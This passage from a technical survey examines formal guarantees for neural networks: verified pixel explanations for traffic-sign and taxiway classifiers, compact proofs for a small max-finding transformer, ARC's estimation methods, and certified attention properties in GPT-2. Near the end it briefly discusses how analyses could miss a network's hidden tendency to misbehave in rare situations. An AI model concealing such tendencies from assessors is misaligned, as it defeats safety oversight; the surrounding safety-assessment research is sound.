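A more promising approach is to put an image generator in front of the network and verify the two together. Ladner and colleagues describe this setup for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variations in the scene, and draws the camera's view. The combined network has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and an engineer can state the neighbourhood in metres and degrees. Nine tools settled all 60 properties. These results apply only to images the generator can draw, so a developer would still have to show that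 it can draw the images the real camera will capture.

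## Traffic-sign classifiers: explanations that say which pixels may change

A guaranteed radius treats every pixel alike. Someone approving a traffic-sign classifier may also want to know which pixels the answer depends on, because a network that recognises stop signs partly from the trees behind them could fail on a street without trees.

The usual tool is a saliency map, which colours the pixels that seem to matter most. The simplest kind uses the gradient of the chosen label's score and gives a pixel a bright colour if a tiny change to it would change the score a lot.

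In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tested whether images that look the same get similar maps. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly and randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 brightness steps out of 255. The network's labels stayed the same, but for all three kinds of map, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the maps mostly stayed the same under this noise. Deliberately chosen changes of the same size altered the maps more. In a photograph of a truck, one such change moved the bright area of the map to a cloud above the truck, while the network still classified the image as "trailer truck".

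The reason is geometric. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces. The gradient is constant within a piece and jumps at the boundary with the next one, although the score itself does not jump. Take the score

ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2,

which always equals the larger of the two inputs. At (0.51, 0.50), only x1 affects the score, so the map marks x1. At (0.50, 0.51), the map marks x2 instead. The score is 0.51 both times.

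Ghorbani and colleagues point out that both maps are correct, because each describes the network's sensitivity at its own image. A map for one image is therefore a poor guide to the next. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* that later work by Wicker and others certifies that gradient-based maps stay stable under small changes. But a stable map doesn't prove that the network's answer will stay the same.

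### Freeing pixels one at a time

For a given image and ε, a verified explanation is a set of pixels with a proof that, as long as they keep their values, no change to the other pixels within ε can alter the classifier's answer. Many papers call this an abductive explanation. The proof is an ordinary proof of local robustness, but for a smaller neighbourhood in which only the free pixels (those outside the set) vary.

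The set of all pixels always qualifies, so only a small set is informative. To find one, a program tries to free the pixels one at a time, calling a verifier for each. Suppose an image has four pixels, A to D, and the margin is 10. Within ε, a change to A can lower the margin by up to 8, and changes to B, C and D by up to 3 each. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose these effects add up. If the program tries the pixels in the order B, C, D, A, it makes four calls:

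| Pixels allowed to change | Lowest possible margin | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B | 7 | B is free |
| B, C | 4 | C is free |
| B, C, D | 1 | D is free |
| B, C, D, A | −7 | A must stay fixed |

The explanation is A alone. If the program starts with A instead, it can free A because the margin stays at least 2. Freeing any other pixel as well could lower the margin to −1, so B, C and D must all stay fixed, and the explanation consists of those three pixels.

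Both explanations are minimal: letting any one of their pixels change would break the guarantee. Only the first is as small as possible. Finding the smallest explanation for a real image takes far too much computation, so programs usually try the least sensitive pixels first to make a small explanation more likely.

The program can't save time by checking each pixel separately and combining the results, because changing A and B together can flip the classifier's answer even though each of the four pixels is safe to change on its own.

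### VeriX on digits, signs and taxiways

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) implemented this procedure in *VeriX*. VeriX measures how much the score changes when it deletes or inverts each pixel, then tries to free the pixels in order from least to most sensitive. Its verifier is Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. They tested VeriX on handwritten digits and on the ten most common signs in GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs.

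| | Digits | Traffic signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixels per image | 784 | 1,024 |
| ε, as a share of the full brightness range | 5% | 0.5% |
| Average explanation, least sensitive pixels first | 181 pixels | 357 pixels |
| Average explanation, random order | 294 pixels | 384 pixels |
| Average time, least sensitive pixels first | 175 seconds | 854 seconds |

Each of these networks has only 20 ReLUs, and they are right on 92% of digits and 94% of signs.

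The explanations for traffic signs mostly stayed inside the sign, such as on the arrow of "keep right" or the number in "50 mph". Those for digits included many black background pixels, because VeriX found counterexamples when it tried to free them. For a handwritten 1, some background pixels had to stay black to rule out an 8, and others to rule out a 5 or a 2.

Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with Anchors, an older method that picks out image segments by sampling and gives no proof. They pasted Anchors' segments onto other images. The classifier labelled one "keep right" sign "yield" with 99.92% confidence, and only 15 of 100 traffic-sign explanations preserved the prediction across 1,000 new backgrounds each. The paper lists VeriX at 100%, but that figure is for changes of at most 0.5% per pixel, a much easier test than replacing the whole background.

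Wu and colleagues also applied VeriX to a network that uses images from a camera on an aircraft's wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline of a taxiway. This network returns a distance rather than a label, so the guarantee is that the estimate stays within a set tolerance. The explanations included the centreline, a more distant line, and sometimes an area at the bottom of the image where the centreline might appear. From these results, they suggest that modest changes in brightness, such as those caused by weather, would not compromise taxiing. That doesn't follow, because a change in the weather alters the whole image, including the pixels that the guarantee requires to stay fixed.

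### Faster methods and larger networks

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) speeds up the search in three ways. Its program, FaVeX, tries to free pixels in large batches first, then one at a time. It reuses the verifier's splits of earlier problems. It also starts each search for a counterexample from the result of the previous search and changes only the newly added pixels. On a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs, these changes cut the average time from 688 seconds to 30, with the same verifier and explanations of the same size.

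On this network, the size of the explanations depended heavily on the order in which the pixels were tested. With VeriX's order, explanations averaged 852 of the 1,024 pixels. FaVeX calculates how low the margin could fall if each pixel changed alone, and starts with the pixels that could lower it least. Its explanations averaged 287 pixels for the same network, images and ε. An assessor who saw only the larger explanations could easily conclude that the network needs almost the whole image.

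On a network with 230,000 ReLUs, the verifier often times out before it can determine whether a pixel is free. The standard method then adds the pixel to the explanation and keeps it fixed. When De Palma and colleagues tried this on three CIFAR-10 images at ε = 16/255, it took an average of seven hours per image and fixed 731 pixels, all because of timeouts. They then let the undetermined pixels keep varying during the rest of the search, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The time fell to 1.8 hours. The explanations were about the same size, at 733 pixels, but 467 of those pixels had a counterexample. It is unknown whether the other 266 need to stay fixed.

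*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Airbus, the Hebrew University and elsewhere, frees many pixels at once. It uses the linear limits that CROWN calculates, in which the damage from each pixel adds up, as in the four-pixel example. FAME works out the worst damage each pixel could do and frees a whole group if the total is too small to change the answer. The limits are loose when every pixel can vary, so FAME first calculates them for images in which only some pixels change. After freeing a group, it recalculates the limits and looks for more pixels to free.

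They compared FAME with VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX, at ε = 0.01 on traffic signs:

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 seconds | 322 pixels, 7 seconds |
| Fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 seconds | 333 pixels, 5 seconds |

FAME was much faster on both networks, but its explanations were larger on the second. Its limits are loose, so it can keep a pixel fixed when an exact verifier would free it. The paper describes its test networks as medium to large, but these two have 20 ReLUs each.

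FAME also produced explanations for a small residual network on CIFAR-10, where VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. FAME took about 32 minutes per image at ε = 2/255. Boumazouza and colleagues report that the main stage freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels, but that the complete process freed an average of 241. The later steps can only free more pixels, so the two averages may cover different sets of images. With either figure, more than half of the pixels have to stay fixed.

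### Guarding against one dangerous mistake

Wang and colleagues criticize VeriX for treating all wrong answers alike. Mistaking a stop sign for "60 km/h" is far more dangerous than mistaking it for "no passing". Their tool, ViTaX, lets the user name the dangerous label. It ranks the pixels from most to least effect on that label's score. It then finds the longest run of pixels from the top of this list that can all change by up to ε while the verifier still proves that "stop" scores higher than "60 km/h".

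A ViTaX explanation lists the pixels that may change while all the others stay fixed, which is the opposite of a VeriX explanation. Suppose the four-pixel classifier has only two labels. ViTaX would start with A, the most sensitive pixel, and stop before adding a second one, so its explanation would be A. VeriX, with the better order, also gives A. The ViTaX explanation means that the answer will not change if only A changes, whereas the VeriX explanation means that the answer will not change if everything except A changes.

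Wang and colleagues report that ViTaX's explanations average 31 pixels on traffic signs, compared with 765 for VeriX, and count the lower number as an advantage. But fewer pixels make a ViTaX guarantee weaker, because only the pixels in the explanation may vary, whereas they make a VeriX guarantee stronger, because the pixels outside the explanation may vary. ViTaX takes 47 seconds compared with 1,536 for VeriX, but it solves an easier problem that needs only a few verifier calls.

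The proof compares only two labels, so the network's output could still change from "stop" to "no passing" on inputs the guarantee covers. That may be acceptable if a safety analysis has shown this mistake is harmless. An assessor would need a separate proof for each dangerous label.

### What an assessor can use

A verified explanation gives an assessor a precise claim to check with a single verifier call, which fixes the listed pixels and lets the rest vary. Finding the explanation can take hundreds of calls. The claim covers only one image, and only changes that leave the listed pixels exactly as they were. Real cameras add noise to every pixel, so the guarantee is very weak evidence of how the network will behave on the road.

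The explanation may be more useful as a clue to what the network relies on. If it includes many pixels outside the traffic sign, the network may be using the background. But it may include those pixels only because of the order in which the program tried them, or because the verifier timed out. An explanation that leaves out the background also doesn't prove that the network ignores it. In the four-pixel example, changing B alone can't flip the answer while A is fixed, but changing both can.

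An assessor worried about the background can test it directly by fixing every pixel of the sign and letting all the background pixels vary by up to ε. The verifier then either proves that these changes can't alter the classifier's answer or finds a counterexample in which they do. This takes one verifier call and doesn't depend on the order of the pixels.

None of these methods shows why the network uses the pixels it does. If an explanation includes the letters on a stop sign, the network might be responding to their shapes, to the contrast between white and red, or to a pattern that people don't notice. Finding out requires looking at the features inside the network.

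Large explanations are also hard to read, and their size depends heavily on ε. For one handwritten 0, Wu and colleagues found that every pixel was free to change at ε = 1%, so the explanation was empty. As ε grew, more pixels had to stay fixed. On the network with 230,000 ReLUs, De Palma and colleagues found that a standard explanation of one digit covered too much of the image to be informative. The pixels with counterexamples covered only a small part of the image and showed a recognisable way for that digit to turn into another.

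## A transformer that finds the largest number: proofs built on reverse engineering

The explanations for traffic signs list the pixels that an answer depends on, but don't show how the network gets from those pixels to a label. For a very small network, researchers can work out most of the computation by hand. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether that understanding makes it easier to prove how a network behaves. Their network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and returns the largest. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to run them all, so the team could compare the accuracy each proof guaranteed with the network's true accuracy.

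The network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with one layer and one attention head. It represents each number as a list of 32 values. The head gives each of the four numbers an attention score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, with each weight proportional to e raised to the power of the score. It uses these weights to average the four lists, and the network uses the average to calculate a score for every possible answer from 0 to 63. The last number in the input also affects the answer scores through a path that bypasses the head.

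Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies of this network from different random seeds. On average, the copies gave the right answer on 99.92% of inputs.

### How the network finds the largest number

The team reverse engineered one copy and then confirmed that the same explanation fits the other 150. A number's attention score depends almost entirely on its size, and hardly at all on its position or on the last number in the input. The score rises by about 1.236 each time the number increases by 1. Since e^1.236 is about 3.44, each number gets about 3.44 times as much weight as the number one below it, so 41 gets about 3.44 times as much as 40.

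The head then copies whatever it attends to. Full attention on 41 raises the score for the answer "41" about 21.7 points above the average score for the other answers. Copying can fail for numbers below about 7, but the largest of the four numbers is that small in only about one input in 7,000.

We can use these averages to predict what happens when one number changes slightly. The "lead" below is the score for the largest number minus the score for the next largest, ignoring the direct path.

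| Input | Weight on the largest number | Lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12, 5, 20, 41 | almost 100% | 21.7 |
| 12, 5, 39, 41 | 92% | 18.3 |
| 12, 5, 40, 41 | 77% | 11.9 |
| 12, 5, 42, 41 | 77% | 11.9 |
| 40, 40, 40, 41 | 53% | 1.5 |

Changing 20 to 21 in the first input would make no noticeable difference, but changing 40 to 42 in the third input correctly changes the network's answer from 41 to 42. So, as with the collision-avoidance networks, an engineer would not want local robustness everywhere.

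Close values are the hard case because the weight on the runner-up counts against the right answer. In the last row, the input has three copies of 40 and one 41, and 41 comes out ahead only because 3.44 is greater than 3. The direct path typically contributes about 2.5 points to a score, so it could change the answer on such an input. The averages predict the network's behaviour very well on most inputs, but a proof also has to account for everything they leave out.

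### Turning the mechanism into a proof

Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations its program performs. They devised 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 copies.

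The longest proof runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works. It takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) operations. The team chose inputs of four numbers because that was the longest input for which this brute-force proof was feasible.

The cubic proof uses the fact that the head blends its inputs. If neither 17 nor 30 can make the network give an answer other than 41, a mixture of the two can't either. The program can therefore confirm the answer for 41, 17, 30, 5 by checking simpler inputs such as 41, 17, 17, 5 and 41, 30, 30, 5, which contain at most three different values (the largest number, the last number and one other). There are at most 64³, or about 262,000, combinations of three values, and the program assumes the least favourable order for each. The proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute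 force and guarantees an accuracy of 95.31%.

The sub-cubic proof also uses the rule that attention grows with a number's size. A number far below the largest gets so little weight that its exact value hardly matters. The program treats all such numbers as one group and assumes that the network copies whichever would do the most harm. This avoids checking every combination of three values, but lowers the guarantee to 70.2%.

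The accuracy depends partly on how terms are grouped before the program finds their minimums. Suppose one part of the network contributes y to the margin and another contributes −y plus an error between −1 and 1, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is never below −1. If the program minimizes each part separately, it gets 0 and −11, because it lets y be 0 in one part and 10 in the other. Interval arithmetic loses precision in the same way. Moving the average of the second part, −y, into the first part beforehand changes the minimums to 0 and −1, which gives the right total. Without this step, the sub-cubic guarantee drops from 70.2% to 34.9%.

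| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average of 151 copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without moving the average | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified direct path | 2^21 | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the simplification error | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

The last guarantee covers the equivalent of about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. The network is as accurate as before, and only the method of bounding the error has changed.

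The sub-cubic proof isn't worthwhile for a network this small. It guarantees 25 percentage points less accuracy in order to cut the computation from 34 million operations to 2 million, and a computer can do either almost instantly. The reduction would matter for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, because 50,000³ is 50,000 times larger than 50,000².

### Assuming the worst about whatever is left over

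Researchers often test an interpretation of a network by ablation, removing or replacing the parts that should be unimportant if the interpretation is right. If the network still works, the interpretation probably includes the parts that matter. For example, when Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on attention, average accuracy hardly changed (from 99.92% to 99.93%).

A proof needs a harsher form of ablation, called pessimal ablation. The program replaces the unexplained parts with the most damaging values they could take on any input. If the model still gives the right answer, it will do so whatever values those parts actually take.

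For the direct path, the program in the sub-cubic proof finds the most harmful contribution that any last number could make, instead of calculating the effect for every pair of largest and last numbers. Suppose this contribution could reduce the lead by 6 points. The input 12, 5, 40, 41 would pass, because its lead is 11.9. The input 40, 40, 40, 41 would fail and count as a wrong answer, even if the network gets it right.

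Close values can't explain all of the lost accuracy, though. The two largest numbers are equal or differ by one in only 9% of inputs, while the sub-cubic proof fails to confirm 30%. Many of the inputs it fails to confirm must therefore have a largest number that is ahead by two or more.

### Why small errors compound

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices of weights. The product consists almost entirely of one pattern, in which attention rises with the size of the number. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so ignoring the others changes the scores little. But multiplying the matrices takes many operations, so a shorter proof has to avoid it.

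Gross and colleagues therefore tried simplifying each matrix separately. Each simplification left out only a little, but the proof had to allow for the omitted parts combining in the most damaging way possible. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. For the same reason, multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives far too loose a bound.

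In practice, the omitted parts mostly don't align. Using that in a proof requires explaining why, and noise has no obvious structure that would explain it. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation a person could understand. They encountered this problem in a single layer, and each additional layer can multiply the unexplained errors.

They also could not shorten the part of the proof about copying. The network copies 64 different numbers through lists of only 32 values, and they did not understand how. The program had to multiply out the matrices to check that copying works.

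Both failures fit the paper's main conclusion, that shorter proofs require more understanding. To measure understanding, Gross and colleagues counted how many values each proof leaves to be calculated. Brute force leaves about a billion, one for each possible answer on each input. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, and the sub-cubic proofs leave between 4,000 and 8,000. The link between shorter proofs and more understanding is partly built in, because the team designed the shorter proofs around its own interpretation.

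Comparing copies gives better evidence. Some sub-cubic proofs assume that attention follows a single pattern, and they gave stronger guarantees for the copies where this assumption was closer to the truth. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, the accuracy of the assumption accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee. A proof can therefore be used to test an interpretation. If two proofs are equally long, the one based on the more accurate interpretation should give the stronger guarantee.

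### A guarantee about the average

Unlike a certificate for one image, a guaranteed accuracy of 95.31% covers all 16.8 million inputs at once. But it allows for up to 787,000 wrong answers, and we can't tell from the figure alone which inputs those are. In about a million inputs, the second-largest number is one below the largest. The network could fail on more than three-quarters of those and the guarantee would still be true.

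The guarantee also assumes that every input is equally likely. Someone who mainly used the network to compare close values could get much lower accuracy. Gross and colleagues say their method extends to other distributions, but the user would have to specify one and calculate a new guarantee.

A local guarantee is easy to get here. If each number in 12, 5, 40, 41 can change by at most 1, the neighbourhood contains 81 inputs, and running the network on all of them shows whether the guarantee holds. Photographs have too many nearby inputs to check this way.

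Running the network on random inputs also gives an estimate of its average accuracy. With 10,000 inputs, the estimate would usually be within a tenth of a percentage point of the true figure, which is far more informative than a guarantee of 70%. A proof has no sampling error, but it would be worth the effort only if it established something that sampling can't, such as a very low rate of dangerous failures.

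### Other small networks

Interpretability researchers need a way to choose between rival explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe a case, first pointed out by Wu and others (2024), in which two teams studied the same kind of network and published contradictory explanations that had both seemed valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared four approaches to interpretability and consider compact proofs promising because the method favors explanations that are both accurate and simple. They also name two later works on compact proofs, by Wu and others (2024) and Jaburi and others (2025).

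The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, has since studied other tiny trained networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes a collection of these networks, released in January 2026, which range from 8 to 1,408 parameters. For practical purposes, ARC judges an analysis of a network by whether it can be used to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as sampling would. ARC has a separate test for full understanding, which it generally considers harder to pass.

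The networks it studied longest read a sequence of numbers and return the position of the second largest. The smallest has ten parameters and reads two numbers, so its task is to find the smaller one. The difference between its two scores is always a·x₀ − b·x₁, where a and b are positive and depend on the region of the input. In the regions that matter most, a and b agree to about one part in 2,000, so the network switches answers very close to the line where the two numbers are equal, but not exactly on it. It is wrong for inputs that fall between that line and the point where it switches. The size of this gap gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

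ARC more or less understands the next network as well, which has 32 parameters and reads three numbers, but it failed to understand one that has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden units do. One unit, for example, approximately tracks the largest number seen so far, excluding the most recent one. They used the idea to build a 99% accurate network by hand. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's units to units in their own, and they had no way to handle the approximation errors, which grew as they moved on to more complex units. So although they knew a good method for the task, they couldn't use it to predict how often the trained network is right.

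### Estimating instead of proving

ARC addresses the compounding problem by no longer assuming the worst case. If nobody knows of a reason for many small errors to push in the same direction, an estimator can treat them as independent, and most of them cancel. Random noise barely changes a linear classifier's score for the same reason.

*Competing with sampling* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates what such an assumption can achieve. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure suggests that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe can be estimated at about 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million samples, whereas observing a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸. ARC conjectures that for any type of network,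 an estimator given a short description of the network's structure can do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation.

The strongest result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The paper estimates the average output of MLPs with random weights when the inputs follow a bell curve. An MLP is a plain network of fully connected layers, like the small examples used earlier.

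A single ReLU illustrates the method. If its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, which can be calculated without sampling. In a wide network with random weights, each unit's input is also close to a bell curve because it is the sum of many small contributions. The program starts from the known distribution of the network's inputs and calculates the averages in each layer and how the units vary together. It also calculates some higher-order statistics, called cumulants, that measure departures from a bell curve, and drops all cumulants above a chosen order on the assumption that they are small. Unlike bound propagation, it passes a description of the likely values from layer to layer.

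With layers 256 units wide, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating rare events. In networks with four hidden layers, it used about as much computation as 5,695 samples, and its typical error was below 30% for events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000. That many samples would almost always contain no such event.

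These networks were untrained. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains that in a trained network, particular high-order departures from a bell curve can become important, and someone would have to specify which ones the program should keep. ARC has reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. The 2025 talk *Low probability estimation* reports that on small transformers with one to four layers, methods that use the network's internals beat simple sampling but not the best methods that treat the network as a black box.

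Even on random networks, better sampling still competes strongly with analytic methods. In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited outsiders to improve on ARC's estimators. One entrant reported in *[Phase 1 write-up] Variance reduction beats closure refinement* that the team had spent most of its effort on an analytic method, which lost to a refined form of sampling. In the next phase, 504aldo described in *Everything we tried* an entry based on ARC's method that was in about tenth place while the contest was still running.

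An estimate without a proof can be wrong with no warning. Wu and colleagues proved a limit on their method's average error over random networks with polynomial functions in place of ReLUs, but the error for one particular network could be much larger. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that an estimator built on such assumptions "could have terrible performance". He argues that when an assumption fails, some structure in the network must be responsible, and that the estimator would work again if given a description of that structure.

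Finding the structure may be very hard. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program, including a neural network, so thoroughly that no practical analysis of the finished version would reveal how it works. ARC therefore plans to record structure as it forms during training. An authority that relied on the resulting estimates would need the network itself and evidence of how the developer trained it.

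*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* also objects that a description with limited space could easily leave out a hidden tendency to misbehave in rare situations, which is exactly what a safety assessor needs to know about. The description would naturally cover whatever explains the network's ordinary performance, and such a tendency contributes nothing to that performance. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organisation's new executive director puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and says that nobody can yet analyse how a large language model works and use that to predict how often it will solve a simple class of mathematics problems.

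## GPT-2: whether an interpretation still holds on neighbouring inputs

Gross and colleagues could compare their account of the largest-number network with its behaviour on every possible input. A language model accepts far too many inputs for that, so researchers usually study its internals on one input at a time, or on a batch of very similar ones. They might find that part of the model responds to a repeated name, but that part might not respond after a small change to the sentence. Until recently, hardly anyone had tried to prove whether it would.

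Much of this work uses GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its smallest version has 124 million parameters. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each token starts as a list of 768 numbers, its embedding, and each of the model's 12 layers adds to those numbers. A layer has 12 attention heads, which move information between tokens using weights that add up to 1, as in the largest-number network. It also has an MLP, which processes each token's list separately.

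### A circuit for finding the right name

Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 continues with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced it to 26 attention heads in seven groups. Together these heads form a circuit, a set of parts that carries out a task. Roughly, the circuit finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the one that is left. When the model reaches the second "John", one group, the duplicate-token heads, attends to the first "John", which marks the name as repeated.

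The prompts for such studies usually come from templates. The 300 prompts in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, combine four sentence patterns with 29 first names, eight objects and eight places. An explanation that fits one template may not fit another. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), the circuit a search program finds can change when researchers draw new prompts from the same source or switch templates. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), Franco, Rohr and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt. GPT-2's circuits clustered by the order of the names, and the heads received different information in each cluster.

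But a circuit that looks different may still do the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five sizes of another language model, Pythia. The task was always to copy a sequence, but the tokens ranged from rare to common. The circuits had different connections, yet connections found with one group of tokens also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The search program seems to pick one of many equivalent sets of connections, depending on small differences in the input. So anyone who finds a new circuit on a new input should test whether the old one still works there.

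### Proving which token a head attends to

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out to turn observations about single inputs into proofs about neighbourhoods. Their neighbourhood is an L-infinity ball in which every number in every token's embedding can change by up to ε. They certify three kinds of statement about a head:

- **Most-attended token.** The same token gets the largest weight everywhere in the ball.
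- **Attention mass.** The total weight on a chosen set of tokens never falls below a threshold, such as 0.2.
- **Entropy.** The quantity −Σ s log s, where s runs over the weights, stays between two limits. It measures how spread out the attention is. It is 0 when one token gets all the weight, and log n when n tokens share it equally.

A program can start by finding the lowest and highest value of each weight separately, but this ignores the fact that the weights add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three tokens:

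| Token | Lowest weight | Highest weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If the program lets each weight vary on its own, tokens 1 and 2 could tie at 0.5, so it can't prove that token 1 stays ahead. But the weights must add up to 1, and their three lowest values already do. The only possible weights are therefore 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which put token 1 ahead by 0.2.

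The trick also works when the lowest values add up to less than 1. Suppose they are 0.45, 0.2 and 0.15 for tokens 1, 2 and 3, and token 2 could reach 0.5 when considered on its own. The lowest values add up to 0.8, which leaves 0.2 to distribute. Even if token 2 gets all of it, it reaches only 0.4, so token 1 is still ahead with 0.45.

For the most-attended token, the program can skip the weights altogether, because the token with the highest attention score also has the highest weight. It only has to show that no rival's score can catch up with the leader's. An attention score multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so the difference between two scores contains squares and products. Suppose the rival's score minus the leader's is

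−1 + 0.3a − 0.5a² + 0.4ab,

where a and b describe the perturbation and lie between −1 and 1. Since a² is never negative, the term −0.5a² is at most 0. The difference is then at most −1 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.4 = −0.3, and the leader stays ahead. A cruder method might treat a² as the product of two unrelated numbers, which could be as low as −1. Its limit would be −1 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.2, which proves nothing. GPT-2 also rescales each token's list before it computes the scores, so the program has to add an allowance for that step.

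### Two heads with the same label

Wang, Variengien and colleagues had labelled two heads in GPT-2's first layer, 0.1 and 0.10, as duplicate-token heads (the number before the point is the layer, counted from 0). Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 sentences with a repeated name and tried to certify which token each head attended to most at the name's second occurrence. A pair of heads passed only if both passed on the same sentence.

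| Heads | Sentences where the head does its job, without perturbation | Certified at 0.0005 | Certified at 0.001 | Certified at 0.002 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 60 | 60 | 57 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 36 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.10 | | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | | 60 | 60 | 54 |

At a radius of 0.0005, head 0.10 has a certificate for all 60 sentences and head 0.1 for only one, or 1.7%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a gap of 98 percentage points that is invisible when one looks at single inputs. That is an overstatement, because head 0.1 performed its function in only 36 of the unperturbed sentences, so a simple count would have shown that the two heads differ. The count would not have shown that the 36 drop to 1 under a tiny perturbation.

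A missing certificate here probably means that head 0.1's attention is fragile, though a loose bound could also explain it. In a separate test of all the heads in this layer, at radius 0.001, the program certified 70.2% of cases and attacks succeeded in 27.3%, leaving only 2.5% undecided. The conclusion about head 0.1 assumes that the bound is about as tight on the 60 sentences.

A stable head isn't necessarily important, either. Heads 0.3 and 0.4 are the steadiest pair in the table, but neither has the duplicate-token label. Zhang and colleagues found a clearer case in a toy transformer with two heads and 1,218 parameters, trained to find a marked token. The steadier head was the dispensable one, because a head that tracks the marked token has to change its attention when the token moves. They retrained the model from 20 random seeds and removed one head each time. Accuracy under attack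 averaged 84.5% when they used the certificates to choose the head, and 78.5% when they followed a common rule of thumb and removed the head with the smaller gradient.

### A ball with no other sentence in it

The radii in these tests are very small compared with the distance between tokens. Zhang and colleagues measured that distance in BERT-tiny, another small language model. The two closest tokens in its vocabulary are 0.030 apart, and a typical token is 0.106 from its nearest neighbour. A radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3 to 7% of the smaller distance. They did not repeat the measurement for GPT-2, but if its embeddings are similarly spaced, no other sentence lies within the radius of the original. A certificate for head 0.10 would then cover an attacker who can alter the embeddings directly, but not a user who types "Jon" instead of "John".

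They also tried a more realistic neighbourhood on BERT-tiny, the region spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence, which extends up to 3,500 times as far as the ball. Inside the ball, both heads in the first layer passed every test. Over the paraphrase region, one head kept its most-attended token in 43 to 57% of cases and the other in 0 to 57%, depending on the set of paraphrases.

Beyond the first layer, the guarantees are weaker because they rest on an estimate. The program approximates the earlier layers by a linear function and needs a limit on the error. Zhang and colleagues proved a limit, but in their test model it was at least 75 times larger than the error they estimated from samples, even with padding added to the estimate. They therefore used the estimate, multiplied by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, the program certified two of GPT-2's next-token predictions that an attack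 then changed. They raised the factor to 2, and attacks found no further contradictions in 450 checks of the models' outputs. Because they adjusted the factor until the known attacks failed, the results are neither proven nor guaranteed with a stated error probability, so they are not certificates in the sense used for randomised smoothing. The results also quickly become less informative as the radius grows. At a radius of 0.002, the program certified the next token for 40% of 50 texts, while attacks failed to change it for 90%.

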